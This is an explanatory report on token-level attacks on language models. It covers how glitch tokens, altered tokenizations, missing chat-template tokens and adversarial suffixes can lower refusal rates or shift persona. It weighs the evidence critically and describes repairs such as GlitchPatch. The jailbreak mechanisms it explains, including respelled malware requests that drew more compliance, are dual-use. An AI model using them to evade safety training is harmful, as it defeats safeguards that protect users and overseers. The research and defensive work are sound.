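# Can unusual tokens change an AI model's safety behaviour or persona? Token-level attacks and the evidence for them

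## What is a token-level attack, and what could it change?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a few bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and converts each one to an ID number, and the model computes only with these numbers. Most of the tokens a model receives are common pieces of ordinary writing. But its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use, also includes some that hardly anyone ever types, and ordinary tokens can be put in an order that no person would write. Some of these unusual inputs make a chat model answer a request it would normally refuse, produce nonsense, or stop behaving like an assistant, and using them deliberately is called a token-level attack.

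### From a sentence to a reply

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's tokenizer library, uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!" as an example. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Their IDs are 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. A space is usually in the same token as the word after it. GPT-4's older tokenizer also produces six tokens, but it splits "tiktoken" into "t", "ik" and "token". A reader can see the word "token" in the name, but only GPT-4 receives it as a single token.

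The cuts between tokens look arbitrary because they are based on frequency counts, not grammar. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted for translation software. The procedure starts with a text in which every word is split into single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It counts all neighbouring pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many rounds as the designer has chosen. The final vocabulary contains the original characters plus one entry for each merge. The paper's toy example uses a text consisting of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". First "r" joins the end-of-word mark, then "l" and "o" become "lo", "lo" and "w" become "low", and "e" joins the final "r" to make the word-ending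 "er". The word "lower" is not in that text, but the four merges represent it as "low" and "er", so a model that has learned both pieces can use them to process the new word. Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters, so they can represent any input as tokens, including emoji and invisible control codes.

The merge rules always split a given text the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenization. Many other splits are possible. For example, "great" could reach the model as five single-letter tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these alternatives equivalent tokenizations in *GlitchPatch* because they decode to exactly the same bytes.

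An ID is only an address. For each one the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted until it reflects how the token behaves in text. Rare tokens first become a problem here. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately and from a smaller collection of text, as Land and Bartolo point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), so a string may be common enough in that collection to earn its own token and then hardly occur in the text that trains the model. In many models the embedding of such a token stays near its low starting values or shrinks towards zero, and the model has no settled way of handling it. (The title alludes to the best-known case, a token spelled "SolidGoldMagikarp".)

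Before the example sentence's six tokens reach a chat model, the chat software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of text and special tokens that marks who is speaking. A typical template puts one marker before the sentence to open the user's turn, one after it to close that turn, and another to open the assistant's turn. OpenAI's token-counting function for its chat models adds three tokens for every message, the tokens of the speaker's role, and three more that prime the reply. The model therefore receives at least seven tokens that the user didn't type, in addition to the six in the sentence.

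The model then continues the sequence, as every language model of this type does. It computes a probability for each vocabulary entry as the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect), explains that if the marker for the assistant's turn is missing, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it. The guide also compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Their developers trained them with different markers, and each performs far worse with the other's markers.

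### Refusal and persona as learned tendencies

The model produces refusals through the same next-token prediction as the rest of its output, without checking requests against a list of rules. A provider may also place separate filters around the model. Training has made "Sorry, I cannot" likely after some contexts and unlikely after others, and the context includes the template as well as the request.

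In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight chat models the same harmful requests with the normal template and without the special tokens that follow the user's request. Without those tokens, refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B. The fall probably doesn't consist entirely of harmful help, because the experimenters counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a confused reply without such a phrase counted as a non-refusal. Still, a good part of the models' tendency to refuse depended on a few tokens that have no meaning for a human reader.

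The same experimenters looked at the models' internal activity at two places in the sequence. At the last token of the request, the activity grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful. At the last token of the template, it grouped them mainly by whether the model would refuse. The two can come apart. A model can register a request as harmful and answer it anyway, and some jailbreaks appear to work in this way, by lowering the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training or rules should have made it refuse.)

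Refusal seems to involve several patterns of activity inside a model, not just one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals by the "direction" of each, meaning the pattern of internal activity that separates refusing from complying. It finds distinct directions, with refusals on grounds of safety and content policy closer to one another than to refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. However, when the experimenters pushed the model along these directions, they got much the same trade-off each time between refusing too little and refusing too much. A string that weakens one kind of refusal may well weaken others, but this needs testing.

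Training also produces a model's persona, the stable character, tone and self-description it presents. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, recorded the internal activity for each, and found that it varied most along a line from roles resembling the usual assistant (consultant, evaluator) to fantastical ones (ghost, bard). When they altered the activity directly to push a model away from the assistant end, it took on other identities more readily. Some conversations moved models the same way without any direct alteration, notably those with emotionally vulnerable users and those that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that training ties a model "only loosely" to its assistant character. An odd string could plausibly weaken that tie, but these findings are not evidence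 that one does, because the experiments used meaningful conversations and direct changes to internal activity.

### What makes an attack token-level

A token-level attack is an input whose effect comes from which tokens are present, or from how the text splits into tokens, more than from what the words mean to a human reader. If the effect disappears when the tokens change but the meaning stays the same, the tokens were responsible. A made-up story that persuades a model to help with something forbidden usually still works when reworded, so it is not a token-level attack. The definition says "more than" because some attacks rely on both tokens and meaning. For example, a fake system message may work partly through its special tokens and partly through its claim to authority.

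Tang and colleagues give a harmless example that passes the test. The string "fortawesome" is a single glitch token. When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, the model in their example gives a relevant answer about a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", it describes a game about building forts. The experimenters then kept the unspaced text but replaced the token's ID with the IDs of smaller tokens that spell the same string, and the model gave the relevant answer again. Since the text was identical in both runs, the change in tokens must explain the different answers.

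Attackers have several routes to such an effect:

- A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that a model handles wrongly, often because it hardly occurred in training.
- Altered splits and invisible characters leave the text looking the same, or nearly so, while changing the sequence of tokens that the model receives.
- An optimised string, usually an adversarial suffix added to the end of a request, comes from an automated search that swaps tokens until the wanted reply becomes likely.
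- Structural tokens, which normally mark turns and speakers, can mislead a model about who is speaking when they turn up inside a message.
- A planted trigger is a token or phrase that affects a model because someone trained or altered the model to react to it.

The definition concerns the form of the input, not its purpose. Some token-level attacks are jailbreaks. Others are used for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model processes, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Others only cause malfunctions.

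### Four outcomes that people run together

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a soup recipe and adds a strange string. The string could change the reply in four ways. The model might malfunction, for example by misspelling every ingredient, repeating one syllable for a page or describing a bicycle. Its refusals might change, so that it declines to give the recipe. A string can also make a model comply with a request it normally refuses, and this gets most of the attention. The model might lose the assistant role and write the user's next question, or text that resembles a page from a cookery forum. Finally, it might adopt a persona the attacker chose, such as a gruff ship's cook, and keep it up for the next ten questions.

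Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for another. If a model cannot spell a token, the token's embedding is poor, but the model may or may not refuse less when the token is present. A gibberish response to a dangerous request is neither a refusal nor help. Anecdotes most often skip the step from showing that a model lost its assistant role to showing that it adopted a persona the attacker chose. In steering experiments by Lu and colleagues, a small push away from the assistant end made models take on the roles named in their instructions, but a stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical voice that nobody had requested. A claim about a chosen persona requires that the attacker name the character in advance, that the character persist across varied questions, and that the string produce it without a plain instruction to play the part.

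### What would count as evidence

Two screenshots, one of a model refusing a request and one of it complying with a string attached, are weak evidence that the string made the difference. Models also change their answers without any string. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, with different random seeds and at different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests changed label at least once among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the output should hardly vary, 5% to 12% changed over five runs. Some of that is noise in the automated labelling, and the models are small, but a before-and-after comparison still needs as many runs of the same request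 without the string as with it.

It also needs matched control strings, because any addition lengthens the input and moves the request further from the end of the sequence. Comparing the added string with a random string of the same length, or with a near-copy such as "fort awesome" for "fortawesome", shows how much of the effect comes from the particular tokens.

Then there is the number of attempts. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

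1 − (1 − p)^k

A string that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of working at least once in a hundred tries. The 87% matters to someone defending against an attacker who can retry freely, and the 2% to someone who wants to know what the string does to a typical reply. Comparing the string's success over a hundred tries with the bare request's success on a single try exaggerates the string's effect. If the bare request succeeds 1% of the time, it also has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. The string has then doubled a small chance, but comparing 87% with 1% would make the effect look far larger.

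Published success rates for jailbreaks are not always comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known search method for adversarial suffixes. The first figure used the best of 392 sampled responses to each request, while the second used a single response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 unmodified requests fifty times at a very high temperature, and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. The best of seventeen jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating the unmodified request is clearly a baseline that any new string should beat. Many of the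 160 requests were also tame. For example, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is not a safety failure.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and have the same p, but an average can hide large differences between requests. If a string works 4% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest, its average is 2%, but a hundred tries per request will succeed at least once on only about 49% of requests. A hundred failures in a row also do not show that a string is harmless, because a string with a true success rate of 3% would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

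Someone or something must also decide what counts as a success, and in large studies this judge is usually another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a string that never works at all and a judge that is wrong about 2% of failures. On single tries the measured rate is 2%. If the experimenter makes a hundred tries per request and counts any hit, and the judge's errors are independent, it is 87% again, and every one of those successes is false.

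*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that errors of this kind are common. It compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models under five forms of attack, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result excludes the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. But reported success rates count only flagged outputs. Success rates were most inflated for an attack that samples up to 10,000 variants of a request, as the arithmetic above would predict. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that unreadable suffixes may be especially prone to the problem because they tend to produce rambling or invented answers that a judge mistakes for compliance. A study of strange strings should therefore have people check a sample of its judge's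 verdicts on outputs from the same attack and the same model.

Finally, a result is specific to the model version and interface tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because their providers update or withdraw them without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Users of a deployed model also reach it through the provider's standing instructions and filters, and the chat window may strip special tokens that a researcher can insert freely into a downloaded copy. Tokens can also differ between versions. The tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o split the string "tiktoken" differently, and a string that is one badly trained token in one model can be three ordinary tokens in its successor.

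## Do glitch tokens weaken safety, or only confuse the model?

Glitch tokens certainly confuse models. Researchers have documented this since early 2023, and anyone with a downloaded model can reproduce it. The evidence that glitch tokens also weaken refusals is newer, and the main figures come from one research group. Its experiments point to a real effect on three open-weight models but lack a comparison that would show how large the effect is.

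### The strings that ChatGPT could not repeat

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding these tokens by accident while developing a way to generate prompts automatically. They sorted the vocabulary of GPT models into clusters of tokens with similar embeddings. When they looked up the token nearest to the middle of each cluster, the same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading spaces are part of the tokens.) The strings had no connection with the clusters, but their embeddings were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary.

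When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings, it could not repeat them. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". For most of the odd tokens, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, because it let them set the temperature to zero. They used twelve wordings of a polite request to repeat a string. Some replies were evasions such as "I can't hear you." Others contained a different word or spelled out letters unrelated to the string. A few were insults, such as "You're a jerk" in response to the token "StreamerBot". Some tokens gave different answers on repeated runs, even at temperature zero. The researchers guess that the model gives several continuations almost equal probability, so tiny rounding errors decide between them.

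To find out how common such tokens were, they ran the whole vocabulary through GPT-3 and then gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT in lists of fifty. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374. They described about 241 of these as "merely confused", mostly fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". They called the other 133 or so "truly weird". ChatGPT appeared to have been patched by 14 February 2023, when they updated their post, but the davinci-instruct model still behaved strangely in OpenAI's playground for developers.

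Reports on other models also describe confusion. *An examination of GPT-2's boring yet effective glitch* reports that certain tokens consistently make GPT-2 produce nonsensical text about gaming, mythology and religion. Similar probing of two small Qwen chat models produced only "word salad", according to *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, a page of Vauban's software documentation. Garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, includes a test with a hundred possible glitch tokens, and its documentation describes their effect as less stable performance.

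These findings say little about safety, because repeating a string breaks no rule. Some of GPT-3's replies did sound like refusals, for example "You are not authorized to access this information." They were probably stock phrases from web pages, since the same kind of request also produced jokes, insults and misspellings. (The token " petertodd" drew replies with a sinister tone, which bear on persona more than on refusal.)

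### Why a vocabulary contains tokens its model hardly knows

Rumbelow and Watkins thought many of the strings looked like scraps of online shop software, Reddit user names and logs from gaming platforms. They suspected that OpenAI had used such text to build the tokenizer but left most of it out of training. *Glitch Token Catalog* later searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, for tokens that rarely appeared in it. The text around them was enough to trace all but two of the unidentified strings on an earlier list of GPT-2 glitch tokens.

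A comparison by Land and Bartolo supports the explanation more directly. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B built its tokenizer from the same text collection they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data. The pattern is the same for GPT-2's tokenizer, with 49 and 67 confirmed tokens in two sizes of GPT-2, but 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, which other developers trained on their own data. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on the confirmed lists for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2. The merging procedure adds to the problem because the tokenizer keeps every intermediate piece. For example, " TheNitrome" remains in the vocabulary even though it is hardly ever used once " TheNitromeFan" has been built.

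Land and Bartolo look for such tokens in the model's own numbers before they ask it anything. Many models store a vocabulary twice: one table holds the input embeddings, and another holds the output embeddings, which the model uses to score each token as a possible continuation. When the tables are separate, the sign of neglect is a very short input embedding, one whose numbers have stayed or shrunk close to zero. (The shrinking comes from a common training setting called weight decay.)

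Some models use a single table for both purposes, and then length is a poor guide, because every training step also adjusts the scores of tokens that do not occur. It pushes all the tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo find this direction by averaging the output embeddings of tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders. Calling the average u and the output embedding of token i e_i, they compute

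distance_i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is zero if the token points in exactly the same direction as the unused ones, and it grows as the directions diverge.

Either measure ranks tokens without a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% on the model. They use repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next, and they confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. In most models they confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. Because OLMo's training data are public, they could also check the measures against how often each token occurred in training, and found a close match. Testing nearly the whole OLMo vocabulary instead of the top 2% raised the number of confirmed tokens only from 175 to 191.

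### How the test changes the count

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, sorted glitch tokens by type and by the symptoms they cause. They observed that the tokens cluster in embedding space, and built a detector, GlitchHunter, that searches for these clusters. They also widened the test by asking models to spell a token and give its length, as well as repeat it.

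In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues use all three tasks and label a token a glitch if the model fails any of them. By this standard, glitch tokens make up 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) to 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of the vocabulary in the ten open-weight models. That is more than ten times the share Land and Bartolo usually found.

Part of the difference comes from the length task, in which the model counts a token's characters. This is hard for a model that receives whole chunks of text as single numbers. Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 glitch tokens if any failure counts, 23,706 without the length task, and 16,884 if only a failure to repeat the token counts. Across the ten models the total falls from 265,098 to 146,079. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so the failures can't come only from a general inability to count. But the characters in a long or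 unfamiliar fragment are harder to count than those in a short word, and a model may miscount them even if the fragment's embedding is well trained.

Counts of glitch tokens differ widely even when repetition is the only test. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues list 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo tested only 2,540 candidates and required the model to be almost incapable of producing the token. Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry with a single prompt wording and required an exact match. A model that completes "bsite" to "website" fails their test, as does one that only drops a leading space, if the rule is applied literally.

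The wider test also measures the model's skill. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B share a tokenizer, but the 8B model has 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70B model has 15,878. A random draw from these lists will mostly produce mildly awkward word fragments and only occasionally something as strange as " SolidGoldMagikarp". *GlitchPatch* draws the tokens for its safety experiment this way.

### Repairing a token by spelling it differently

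Tang and colleagues tried to stop two models' tokenizers from producing glitch tokens by deleting the last merge rule behind each one, which leaves only its shorter pieces. This repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke 9.73% and 6.48% of the normal tokens, respectively, and both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. Glitch tokens are often intermediate steps in building normal ones. For example, Qwen's tokenizer uses the glitch token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Without it, the tokenizer splits that common word into three pieces, which the model then handles wrongly.

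GlitchPatch runs the tokenizer with its merge rules unchanged. A small program then replaces only the known glitch tokens with smaller ones, as in the "fortawesome" example. The method relies on models' tolerance for unusual splits of a text.

Choosing the smaller tokens takes most of the work, and GlitchPatch does it once for each model. The program lists ways to spell the glitch token with normal tokens, ranks them by a cheap estimate, and tries up to eight of them on the model. It gives each spelling p of a glitch token g the score

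U(g, p) = N_fix / m − κ × N_reg / m₊ − λ × Δ / B

Here m = 12 is the number of test questions, and m₊ is the number that the model answered correctly with the original token. N_fix is the number of wrong answers that the new spelling corrects, and N_reg is the number of right answers that it makes wrong. Δ is the number of extra tokens, up to a limit of B = 8. The constants κ = 2 and λ = 0.02 set a heavy penalty for making right answers wrong and a light one for extra tokens.

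With one glitch token, for example, the model might get six questions right and six wrong. A spelling that corrects five of the errors, spoils one of the right answers and adds two tokens scores 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. The chosen spelling must also pass seven further questions before it enters the replacement table.

On average, GlitchPatch repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens in the ten models and cut the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. It cannot repair about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly single bytes and very short pieces, because they have no usable alternative spelling.

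Earlier repairs work inside the model. GlitchProber (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) corrects the model's internal activity while it processes a glitch token. GlitchEdit blends the token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens, and keeps the change if the model then behaves better. GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on that activates only when a listed token appears. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, GlitchProber repaired 24.63% of glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 58.39% and GlitchCleaner 70.73%.

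The comparison somewhat favours GlitchPatch, because it selects its spellings using the same three kinds of task that decide whether a token counts as repaired, though with different wording. But GlitchPatch also came first on three tasks not used in the selection: answering questions about a name that contains the token, copying a sentence, and completing a piece of code. Across five models, average accuracy on these tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8% with GlitchPatch, compared with 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 51.9% with GlitchEdit. Tang and colleagues did not run these tasks on normal tokens, so it's unclear how many of the remaining errors are due to glitches.

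Glitch tokens seem to do little harm when the answer does not depend on them. Even by the wide definition, only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one. GlitchPatch changed the input for a total of 489 questions across the ten models, and the result changed for seven, with five answers becoming right and two becoming wrong.

### Do the tokens make refusals less likely?

Land and Bartolo mention that under-trained tokens could "potentially be exploited" to get around a model's guardrails, but they give this as a reason for their work on detection, not as a finding. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that simple methods of using glitch tokens readily bypass safety mechanisms, and that the effect transfers across model families and tokenizers, and to commercial models and moderation systems. Their GlitchEdit method reduced the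 average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. They informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several of the same researchers wrote *GlitchPatch*, which includes a smaller safety test. For each of three open-weight models, Tang and colleagues prepared 1,000 harmful requests, each containing one glitch token drawn at random from that model's list. The model answered each request once at temperature zero, and another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the reply was unsafe. The researchers then repeated the test with each of the four repairs in place.

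| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired (ten models) | Unsafe: Mistral-7B | Unsafe: Qwen3.8-27B | Unsafe: Llama 3.1 70B | Unsafe: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 28.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

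The fall from 23.4% to 6.1% is the best evidence so far that glitch tokens affect refusals through their token IDs rather than the text they spell. The text of each request is identical in both runs, and only the token IDs that encode the odd string differ. If the unsafe replies came from the request itself, or from the presence of a strange word, changing the IDs should have made little difference. With 1,000 requests per model, a drop this large is also unlikely to be due to chance.

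The effect of the IDs may be larger than the averages show, because GlitchPatch has no replacement for some tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B it replaces 89.2% of the glitch tokens, so about 108 of the 1,000 requests probably reached the model unchanged. If the model still gave unsafe replies to these at the original rate of 22.1%, they would account for about 24 of the 49 remaining unsafe replies, and the rate among the changed requests would be below 3%.

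But the test doesn't show what happens when someone adds a glitch token to a request that had none, which is what an attacker would do. Measuring that would require running the same 1,000 requests without any added string. *GlitchPatch* reports no such run, and the abstract of *One Bad Token* gives no figure for one. If the three models give unsafe replies to 6% of the bare requests, the glitch token almost quadruples the rate. If the figure is 20%, the token adds very little, and most of the drop after the repair comes from the respelled string making the models more cautious than usual. If the bare rate is above 23.4%, the token would hinder an attacker.

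To settle the question, a test would need to compare four versions of each request: the request alone, and the request with a glitch token, the same string split into smaller tokens, or an ordinary word, always in the same position. Tang and colleagues state only that each request contains a glitch token. A token that replaces or interrupts the word that makes a request dangerous could hide the danger from the model, which is a different effect from weakening the refusal itself.

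Tang and colleagues also cut off every reply after 64 tokens, or roughly fifty English words, so the judge saw only the beginning. An unsafe verdict probably means the model had started to comply, but doesn't establish that the full answer would have been correct or useful. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled replies. Errors at that rate could hardly produce the whole drop, but they could change its size, and the true rate could be close to zero rather than the reported 6.1%.

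GlitchEdit's result suggests that confusion and weakened refusals are partly separate problems. It repaired fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevented far more unsafe replies. Tang and colleagues attribute this to GlitchEdit's design, which targets unsafe behaviour directly. If unsafe replies came only from the model's failure to read the token, GlitchCleaner should have prevented more of them, because it repaired more tokens.

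The 96.36% in *One Bad Token* is harder to interpret. *GlitchPatch* followed that paper's procedure and describes its own 23.4% as reproducing the earlier findings, but this is only about a quarter as high. Different models or requests, a choice of especially effective tokens instead of a random sample, or repeated attempts could each explain part of the gap. With a 23.4% chance per attempt, twelve independent attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. The abstract of *One Bad Token* doesn't specify how many attempts the 96.36% allows, so the figure should not be read as the chance that a single glitch token defeats a refusal.

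When a glitch token's string is tried on a model with a different tokenizer, it usually arrives as several ordinary tokens. GlitchPatch does much the same on purpose, and the unsafe replies mostly disappeared. If the string still works on the second model, an under-trained embedding can't be the whole explanation, unless both tokenizers have the same under-trained token. Land and Bartolo found one such token, " ForCanBeConverted", in Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3. Where the token isn't shared, the strangeness of the string or the weakness of the second model's refusals may be responsible, and only a run without the string could show which.

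Glitch tokens probably made these three models refuse less often than the same text in ordinary tokens would have. It is still unclear whether they make a useful attack, and no group independent of both repairs has repeated the test yet.

### Do GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 have glitch tokens?

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in all three of these models, citing one online post for each. These posts are much weaker evidence than the measurements in the rest of their paper.

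For GPT-5 they cite Lennart Finke's 2025 LessWrong post "What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data". This is the most relevant of the three citations because the gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can inspect their embeddings for neglected tokens, as Land and Bartolo did with other models. But OpenAI released gpt-oss separately from GPT-5, and even models that share a tokenizer can differ in which tokens they have learned, as GPT-2 and GPT-J do. A neglected token in gpt-oss is therefore only a candidate for GPT-5 until the same string fails there too.

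The source cited for GPT-6 is a user's bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an "infinite token repetition loop". "Token" here refers to the output the model kept repeating, and language models can fall into loops even after ordinary input. A single loop is therefore evidence only of a malfunction. To attribute the loop to a glitch token, the user would have to identify a token in the input that repeatedly triggers it and show that a nearly identical token does not.

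For Claude Opus 5, they cite a LessWrong post by Hruss, "Opus 5 glitch text", which reportedly concerns how the model continues an unfinished phrase. If the phrase consists of common words, it contains no glitch token under any of the definitions above.

The evidence for current open-weight models is much better. Tang and colleagues counted 16,884 tokens that Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat, 21,740 for Gemma 4 31B and 12,204 for GLM-4.7-Flash. All three models date from 2026. *One Bad Token* makes the most relevant claim about closed models, that the effect reaches commercial systems, but its abstract does not identify the versions.

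## Can the same text, split or encoded differently, avoid a refusal?

GlitchPatch works because a model can usually read a word in smaller pieces than its tokenizer would produce. An attacker could exploit this if the model has learned to refuse a request only in its usual split, since a different split would then avoid the refusal without changing a letter. Experiments on small open-weight models show that this can happen. Most deployed models accept only text and split it themselves, so an attacker has to change the text to change the tokens. Invisible characters, misspellings and random typing noise can all change the tokens, but attacks using them have had mixed results.

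### One text, many splits

The word "cat" has two gaps between its letters, and a split either cuts at each gap or doesn't. That gives four splits: "cat", "c" + "at", "ca" + "t", and "c" + "a" + "t". All four decode to the same text, so a reader couldn't tell them apart. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps and therefore up to 2^(n−1) splits, or fewer if some of the pieces are not in the vocabulary. A 40-character request has up to about 550 billion splits, but the tokenizer always produces the same one.

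In training, a model sees almost only canonical splits. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) argue in *Adversarial Tokenization* that what it learns carries over unevenly to other splits. The first stage of training uses so much text that the model learns what words mean even when they are split in many different ways. Safety training comes later and uses far less text, so it may teach the model to refuse a request mainly in its canonical split. They infer this hypothesis about training from how models respond.

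An attack of this kind works only if the model understands the split text well enough to answer the request and its refusal training doesn't cover that split. Otherwise, the attacker gets nonsense or a refusal.

### How well models read unusual splits

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested comprehension in three instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in answering requests. The 20 benchmarks included general knowledge, mathematics and reading. Each model received the questions in the canonical split, in a random finer split, and character by character. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

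An unusual split even helped on a few tasks. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the experimenters grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

Models' tolerance of unusual splits comes from instruction tuning. Without it, models seem to treat the splits as misspellings and imitate them. One such model answered a request for a recipe with phrases like "haviin gauests", although it had evidently identified the topic. Instruction tuning separates the user's turn from the reply, so the model no longer continues in the style of the user's text.

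This finding makes the explanation by Geh and colleagues less obvious. Instruction tuning also uses relatively little text, all of it in canonical splits, yet its effects carry over to other splits. The effects of refusal training might carry over too, and only a direct test can show whether they do.

Altered splits also hurt performance less in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. On average, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its performance with random splits and 20.9% with single characters. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and 16.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% and 41.0%. The losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. On one benchmark, most of the loss remained when the altered splits had almost the same number of tokens as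 the canonical ones, so longer inputs don't explain most of the loss there.

Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3 8B on several splits of each question. Accuracy with random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8% in the best case, and accuracy with canonical splits rose from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss barely changed (8.5% before, 8.6% after). They call the training an effective mitigation, but it seems to have made the model better at the questions without making it less dependent on its tokenizer.

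When an attacker writes in a language other than English, the model's poorer comprehension makes a useful answer less likely. But the model may also have had less refusal training in that language, which would help the attack. It's unclear which effect is larger, because Ghosh and Jyothi measured only comprehension and the harmful requests in *Adversarial Tokenization* are mainly in English.

### Searching for a split that the model doesn't refuse

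Geh and colleagues tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They measured a split's distance from the canonical one by counting the new tokens it contains. On fifteen multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy fell gradually as distance increased.

Geh and colleagues then took one request for malware, sampled 16 splits at each distance from the canonical split, and collected 32 replies to each. The canonical split tended to get the least compliance. For Llama 3, compliance rose with distance and then fell. They suggest that it fell because the model gradually lost the meaning of the request, which fits the idea that an attack needs both comprehension and a gap in safety training.

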